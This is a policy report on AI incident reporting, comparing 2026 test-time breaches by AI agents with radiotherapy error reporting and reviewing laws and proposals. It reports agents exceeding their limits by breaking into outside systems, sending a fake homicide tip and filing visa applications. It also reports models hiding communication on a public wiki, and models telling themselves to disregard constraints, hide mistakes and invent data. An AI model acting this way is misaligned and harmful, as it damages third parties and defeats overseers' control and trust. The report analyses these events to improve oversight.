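Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In the most serious case, Fortune (2026) reported, a model entered a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The company had the same name as the test's fictional target. This was the only case in which the model continued despite apparent evidence that the system was real.

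The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring. The timing also suggests that one company's published report can prompt another to look for similar failures, since Anthropic started looking two days after a competitor admitted one. By contrast, the ROSIS researchers had no example of a clinic that changed its practice after reading another clinic's report.

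Google took much longer to go public. In May its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test that Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers, was running. The test was meant to be offline, but the model had internet access by mistake. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said that the model stopped in each case once it recognised that the target was real, that its staff had contacted the organisations, and that no damage resulted. It did not name the companies or the version of Gemini (TechSpot, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*).

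Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches during testing. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. Each developer could see only its own events, as a single clinic sees only its own planning errors, so Irregular was in the best position to see that the events had a common cause.

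Google's delay probably did little practical harm to the other developers. Irregular had told those affected and fixed the known problems weeks before the news came out, and three competitors had already described similar events. But Google's silence made such breaches look rarer than they were while outsiders were trying to judge how often they happened.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

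Documents tabled in the Australian parliament make OpenAI's notification of the Medicare breach the best-recorded of the year. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence of events. OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

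The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable.

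Neither side handled the notice well. OpenAI emailed an inbox that people use to report flaws somebody might exploit, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although an agent had already exploited it. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but a phone call to a named official would probably have saved several days. The government's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves, and the email then took more than a week to reach the people who coordinate the response to such events.

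### A police tip and 20 visa applications

On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) reported that the model posed as somebody with information about the case. Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months, and the police made it public on 9 October. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources.

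Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems. A police force that receives a plausible tip through its public form has much less evidence to work with, just as a radiotherapy patient cannot feel that a dose is too high. In such cases, the developer may be the only party able to detect the event.

A related problem emerged in December. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that during Anthropic's tests, models had filed 20 applications for temporary visas on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, and Anthropic has since revised its testing process.

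The single application in May was the kind of minor event that a reporting system exists to catch. If somebody had noticed it and asked why a test could reach a real government website, the 19 applications in August might not have happened. Anthropic's large review in late July did not find the police tip that a model had sent only days earlier, and it probably missed the May application too, since more followed. The review may have looked only for break-ins. If so, Anthropic corrected that problem but not the wider one of tests affecting real organisations.

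### How long each event took to come out

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date and a dash marks an unknown one.

| Event | Happened | Developer learned | Those affected heard | Publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 10–12 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 23–30 July | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
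| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic model's police tip | 18 July | After 18 September | By 9 October | 9 October | 83 days |
| Anthropic models' visa applications | May and August | By 5 December | – | By 5 December | 3 to 7 months |

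In most of these cases, the largest part of the delay came before the developer knew about the event. OpenAI took up to 54 of the 97 days in the Medicare case to find the event, and Anthropic took more than 60 of the 83 days in the Philadelphia case. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware would not shorten that period. Developers could shorten it by searching their logs sooner and for more kinds of event. The Gemini case is different because about seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and Google's confirmation.

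The events also came to light in different ways. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves found the Medicare breach, the three Anthropic breaches and the police tip. Irregular, the evaluator, alerted Google, and journalists made the Gemini events public.

Radiotherapy has been slower. The full explanation of the Glasgow overdose took almost nine months, and a detailed account of the New York accident took about four years to reach international readers. But a clinic's error usually affects one patient at a time, while a developer may run thousands of agents at once, so an AI error can be repeated more often during a three-month delay.

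The table covers only events that became public, so the typical delay could be longer. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. All six events in the table are incidents rather than near misses, because each affected somebody outside the company. Gemini's breaches still count as incidents even though Gemini stopped, just as a wrong radiotherapy treatment is still an incident if the radiographer halts it halfway through.

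### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Another case led OpenAI to write disclosure rules. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board. The next day, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

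OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach fell under its ordinary procedure for security incidents, while the wiki posts looked more like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted the distinction but pointed out that the company had already signed a European code with reporting deadlines. The problem resembles one in hospitals, where staff leave many harmful events unreported because they don't think the events are reportable.

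The framework, which OpenAI published on 16 September, deals with misalignment, meaning cases in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and place it on a track:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
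|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. If reviewers reject an employee's view that the company should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership. The company said it would favour openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered. Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep a case to itself.

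Six reports came out with the framework. All concerned unreleased models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*.

| What the models did | Effect outside OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its constraints, in 27 known cases | No |
| During training, GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data | No |
| A model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then made up earnings figures | Yes |
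| Models uploaded data to public websites so that they would have something to cite | Yes |
| Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal server | No |
| Agents with instructions to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites | Yes |

Of the six cases OpenAI published, the three with an outside effect are incidents, though apparently minor ones. The other three are the closest thing to near misses that any developer named here has published, although it isn't clear that anyone stopped the behaviour at the time. Few companies would have had to disclose notes that a model wrote to itself during training, and reports of this kind could show other developers what to look for. However, OpenAI chose which six to publish, so the even split doesn't show how common near misses are. The oldest event dated from October 2025, about 11 months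 before publication.

The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Holding the breach back may have been reasonable while the agency was still securing its systems. But it involved a third party, and such cases generally go on the track with no fixed target. If the 12-day target had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI logged the breach, the public would have heard by 28 August instead of 24 September. The targets also concern publication, whereas the Australian government complained mainly about how late and how casually OpenAI had told it.

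The internal route more directly addresses the failure that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Under the new rules, anyone on the team that saw the message board in late May could have flagged it for review. That would have helped only if the reviewers had understood what it meant and passed it to the people running the tests.

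## Current rules and proposals for AI incident reporting

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California and the European Union already had laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. California officials decided that their law did not apply, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's did. Companies therefore decided for themselves what to disclose in most of the 2026 cases.

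### Who must report, and how fast

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents", and the largest must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation and that companies may not retaliate against employees who report dangers.

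New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model with a shorter deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the three state laws with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
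| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |

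The European Commission's AI Office receives the EU reports. The 2025 code of practice sets specific deadlines where the Act has only a vague one. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report can be brief, but the signatory updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

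The AI Act will also require AI suppliers to report serious incidents to national regulators, once that provision takes effect. Since 2023, China has required AI companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. South Korea also requires reporting. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken into somebody else's system.

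### Why the thresholds missed most of the year's incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one resulting from someone stealing or altering a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other from the developer losing control of the model. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

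The agents at Hugging Face obtained a limited amount of private data and hurt nobody. California said the breach did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have brought in more reports. Fischer and Presta concluded in late November that no breakout had clearly met the threshold.

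British radiotherapy law based its reporting threshold on the size of the overdose rather than the harm. Only 24 of the 181 incidents that departments reported between 2000 and 2006 seemed likely to harm the patient, so a law that required reports only of injuries would have left out the other 157. Clinics could also tell whether to report an incident before any harm appeared.

A threshold for AI could similarly depend on how far an agent went beyond its limits. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, proposed a version of this in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as cases in which a model's conduct could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Because the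 definition includes conduct that could cause a breach, it would cover some near misses. But the proposal covers only break-ins, so it would leave out the false tip to Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications.

Even a broad threshold would not have ensured that the Australian agency heard in time. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. If all these rules had covered the breach, the American deadlines would have fallen on 15 August (72 hours) and 27 August (15 days), and the code's on 17 August. But the reports would have gone to an American state or the AI Office, which might not have passed them on to Australia. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

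### The EU's questions to OpenAI

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear whether the Act required this. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta thought the breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues instead, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

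Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that were probably part of this first round. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting, said the office had found the companies' earlier documents insufficient.

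Accounts of the inquiry differ on what the office found inadequate. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged an incident report from OpenAI inadequate and that an investigation followed. According to Bot Mutiny, the inadequate documents were voluntary disclosures from both companies. If Bot Mutiny is right, the office has asked for more information without settling whether the law required a report.

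In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the law isn't clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting. A developer can therefore leave an event out and argue later that it fell below the threshold, much as British clinics may grade doubtful incidents as minor.

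The inquiry still shows a benefit of having some duty to report, because it gives the AI Office a formal way to ask what went wrong and press for a better answer. Under California's interpretation of its own law, the state was not entitled to even a first report.

### The American guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance uses the federal government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

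The guidance defines a **control incident** as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set, either to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A **near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

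Suppose a developer tells an agent to solve a problem without using the internet, and the agent looks for a way out of its test environment. If it finds a real weakness but the network blocks it, the event is probably a near miss. If it gets out but only reads a public web page, it has caused a control incident. If it then copies a company's files, it has also caused a cybersecurity incident. The second case would resemble a wrong radiotherapy dose that did no harm, which British clinics also record as an incident.

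The definitions leave some cases unclear. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page therefore does not cause a control incident, although the same weak barrier may allow both kinds of event. In Anthropic's test, one model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model was arguably following its instructions, but the operator had clearly meant to confine it to the test. The guidance mentions implicit limits, which suggests that the event should count as a control incident.

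The table compares this definition with OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53, using the incidents from the previous section. The entries are judgements, since no authority has ruled on them.

| Event | OpenAI's proposed amendment | Control incident under the US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Yes | Probably |
| Gemini at three companies | Yes | Probably |
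| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | Yes, if the non-public data counts as confidential | Yes |
| Anthropic model's police tip | No | Probably, as unauthorised contact with an outside party |
| Anthropic models' visa applications | No | Probably, for the same reason |

The broader definition covers more of what happened but is harder to apply consistently. The guidance tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. If every attempt that a firewall blocks counts as a near miss, a busy developer could record thousands a day. The 2008 British definition avoided this by excluding errors that a routine check corrected. The American agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a shared scale, developers' totals will be no more comparable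 than those of British clinics.

Three of the ten recommended practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. The agencies also want developers to let outsiders report control incidents to them through dedicated channels. Philadelphia police could have used such a channel if they had suspected that an AI model wrote the tip.

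The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance appeared after a summer in which many researchers at the AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

### Databases built from the news

Public records of AI incidents come mostly from databases that outsiders maintain. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, and the AI Vulnerability Database. Members of the public submit cases and editors filter them. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incident Monitor, which searches the web for media reports and classifies them (Wei and Heim, longer version of the paper).

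These databases cover harms that a developer might never think to report, such as scammers' use of AI to steal $25.6 million. Journalists also sometimes report incidents that a company has kept quiet, such as Gemini's three break-ins.

The main weakness of public incident databases is that they can include only events somebody has made public. The OECD monitor could not have picked up the Medicare breach until 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and a near miss recorded only in a developer's logs won't appear at all. News reports also seldom contain the details that make a radiotherapy report useful, such as which barriers failed and which one finally worked. Nobody can calculate a reporting rate from these databases, because coverage depends on how newsworthy an event is and no one knows how many agents were running.

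Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that the independent databases often lack industry support and the information needed to learn from incidents. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database came from civil society. ROSIS and SAFRON also struggled to attract reports, but the reports they received came from people who had worked on the treatment and could describe how the error happened.

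Wei and Heim recommended collecting reports from more kinds of people, since knowledge of an event may be spread among developers, customers and victims. They cited a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91% were reported. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%.

### Wei and Heim's seven choices

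Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, to find out how governments might design better reporting systems. They broke the design into seven dimensions. The last two columns apply these to UKHSA's voluntary scheme and SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | UKHSA's scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning | Evidence for policymakers, backed by fines |
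| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, governments and others | Clinics to a public health agency | Developers, and the public through a hotline, to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly near misses and events that reached a patient | Mostly harm |
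| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | The state knows which developer reported |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published analysis and advice | Fines for violations, including failure to report |

A "hazard" here is a flaw in the system, and a "situation" arises when the flaw meets the outside world. For example, a test environment with accidental internet access is a hazard even if no agent has used that access.

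Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually require opposite design choices. To punish a company, a regulator needs its name and proof of what it did. But people describe mistakes more candidly when promised that their accounts won't be used for punishment, so an office that tries to do both will learn less from those who fear a fine. Wei and Heim suggested that governments may need separate systems, each with a single goal.

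In radiotherapy, Britain and the United States both keep voluntary reports separate from statutory ones. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also enforce the EU's AI Act, so a developer that files a thorough report may be supplying evidence against itself. The EU has no separate system where a developer could send the same account just so that others could learn from it.

A separate voluntary system may still fail to attract reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because it is run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. When the railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim thought an AI scheme could also have low participation, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models.

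Mandatory reporting can change behaviour, but much depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts even when the attackers had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies would report very little under SB 53 if they read it as literally.

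### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations for changing the state and EU rules. The second column matches each with an event from 2026.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's warning signs from May became public only after the break-in in July |
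| Include models in training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins at Hugging Face and by Claude and Gemini all began during tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR investigated Hugging Face by invitation, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its agents |
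| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI and Anthropic found older breaches by searching records that they happened to have |
| Test safe harbours, which limit the penalties for early and candid reports | Google made Gemini's break-ins public only when a newspaper asked about them |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Security issues at one evaluator led to similar incidents with several developers' models |

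The last recommendation addresses the weakest part of radiotherapy's systems, which collect reports more reliably than they track whether anyone acted on them. According to GovAI, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

The first, a duty to report near misses, is the hardest to reconcile with radiotherapy's experience. Near-miss reporting is voluntary in British radiotherapy, and Wei and Heim found that it usually is elsewhere too. An inspector who reads a patient's record can discover that a clinic hid an overdose, but has little chance of discovering a near miss that staff did not write down. AI developers' logs may preserve a near miss, which makes a duty to report it easier to enforce. GovAI's proposal on data retention would therefore have to come first, or developers could avoid the duty by not keeping the evidence.

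An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), defines incidents differently. Each developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why its system is safe, before releasing the system to the public. Any event that weakens one of the claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If a developer had claimed that its agents cannot communicate with each other, a hidden message board would be reportable without proof of harm. But the developer chooses the claims, so a vague case would produce few incidents. The rule would also not cover models that break out before release, unless developers had to write the case before testing.

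### The case against wider duties

Many of the objections concern the burden of reporting. Wei and Heim cited figures showing that American companies already face at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of which duplicate each other. An AI developer may soon have to describe one incident to three states and the EU, on different forms and schedules, while its security staff are still trying to contain it. Developers could avoid most of this paperwork if the authorities agreed to accept one form. Radiotherapy has the same problem on a smaller scale, since few clinics with their own records enter events again in SAFRON. Another objection is that regulation will slow AI development, and the federal government has opposed state laws for that reason, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted.

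A more serious objection to GovAI's proposal on near misses is that it could produce too many reports of little value. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew a comparison with cybersecurity, where too narrow a definition misses attacks and too broad a one creates needless work. It added that staff waste time deciding whether an event qualifies when the definition is complicated. OpenAI's search for past breaches covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million contained a near miss, each billion would yield 1,000 reports, about as many as UKHSA handles in a month. A team that knows the field could manage that, but few government offices have one, and the true rate could be much higher. Hospitals have already received more reports than their staff could keep up with.

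A law also needs a definition that companies and officials interpret in the same way, and writing one can take years. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, and warned that the term "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble for AI. The final rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The delay is a good reason to begin with a few clear types of event, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, and add others later.

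Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting incidents. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, so a reporting duty could leave investigators with less evidence. Competitors that share safety information must also consider antitrust law. Yet a company is unlikely to avoid all legal risk by staying silent, since the victim or a journalist may discover the event anyway, as happened to Google. Legal protection like that given to clinics' analyses in the United States could make AI developers less reluctant to record and report incidents.

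Finally, a report can contain details that help an attacker. An agent's break-in often involves both a safety hazard, which usually has to be shared for others to learn from it, and a security flaw, which can be dangerous to share until somebody has fixed it. If OpenAI had published the weakness in the Medicare portal on the day of its discovery, anyone could have used it. Radiotherapy has little experience of this problem, because describing a wrong couch position does not help anyone attack a clinic.

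The risk is a good reason to delay releasing some details, but a weaker reason to keep the whole event from the authorities or the victim. Services Australia needed the technical details immediately to fix the vulnerability. Other developers mainly needed to know what the agent had done and why, which OpenAI could have told them without explaining how the agent got in.

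## Protecting reporters and choosing who receives reports: what carries over to AI

Radiotherapy reporting schemes encourage candid reports in four ways. Managers promise not to punish people who report, the scheme hides reporters' identities, American law keeps analyses of the reports out of court, and the reports go to a body that cannot discipline anyone. Each of these addresses a particular fear, and staff at AI companies have somewhat different fears.

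People who report radiotherapy near misses are often admitting their own mistakes. A planner who typed 220 monitor units instead of 200 has to say so, and may worry about her job. An engineer who finds in the logs that an agent broke into another company is reporting what a product did, and may have had no part in it. She has less to be ashamed of, but her report could bring her employer a lawsuit or a government inquiry. The fear is then mainly the firm's, but the engineer shares it because the firm can dismiss her. Some AI incidents do involve a personal mistake, as probably happened when Irregular's tests, which were meant to be offline, turned out to have internet access.

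### Non-punitive treatment of staff

In a clinic, a promise not to punish reporters helps staff who would otherwise keep quiet out of fear, if they believe it and managers apply it fairly. Staff at an AI company would also have to believe that nobody will punish them for revealing something that embarrasses the firm.

A dispute at OpenAI has probably made that harder to believe. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR.

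OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

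OpenAI has not published its evidence, but the press has reported some of it. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected leaks of model designs. It also noted the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may explain the company's concern about leaks.

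The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and in posts on social media.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by their own account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was the way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation |
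| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He believes the three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

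Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. Neither side says that OpenAI dismissed anyone for filing an incident report, so the case doesn't directly test a promise not to punish reporters. Wang's account comes closest to such a test. OpenAI may have had other evidence against her, but if her account is complete, she made a small slip, admitted it at once and lost her job over it. A clinic with a just culture would ask whether she knew she was doing something wrong, and whether a colleague with the same access might have opened the same message.

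The effect on reporting depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is only their impression, but radiotherapy staff also seem to be influenced more by what happened to a colleague than by a written policy.

An account of how an AI system escaped its controls may reveal how OpenAI builds it, whereas a clinic's report of a wrong couch position gives away no trade secrets. No company could let each employee decide which designs to show to outsiders.

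Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that existing law protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

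American radiotherapy staff have broader protection, because the 2005 Act also covers good-faith reports to patient safety organizations, which are usually private. Lawmakers could accept this because the government lists these organizations and the law binds them to confidentiality. METR has no such status, so an engineer who contacts it depends on her employer's permission. A similar list for AI would answer much of the objection about secrets, because staff would be free to go only to a few vetted bodies.

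Companies could do part of this without a new law. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and any developer could write such a rule. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should apply it, just as a clinic shouldn't leave the judgement to the planner's own manager.

A promise not to punish reporters would not stop the people responsible for a release schedule from overruling a warning. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's September framework lets an employee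 appeal to senior leadership, which would not help if senior leaders had made the original decision. A board committee or an outside body would be better placed to hear the final appeal.

### Anonymity

Anonymity lets a radiotherapist report without her manager knowing, and lets a clinic share an error without the public knowing. RO-ILS offers both.

Hiding a clinic's identity works because many clinics make similar errors. A published case about a patient positioned 2 cm out of place could come from any of about 780 facilities. If the case also mentions a machine that only a tenth of them own, about 78 remain.

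There are far fewer frontier AI developers than radiotherapy clinics, so an anonymous report would be easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has six member firms in its scheme for sharing safety information: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*). A random guess at which of them had sent a report would be right one time in six. A detail that fits half the firms narrows the choice to three, and one or two more would usually identify the sender. The victim may also have made the incident public. After Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, readers of an anonymous report about agents attacking a site that hosts AI models would soon have recognised the incident.

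Removing the details from a report would also remove the lesson. Other developers could learn from the Hugging Face breach because they knew that the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution, and that OpenAI had not applied its monitors to those tests. They would have learned almost nothing from the summary "An agent exceeded its permissions."

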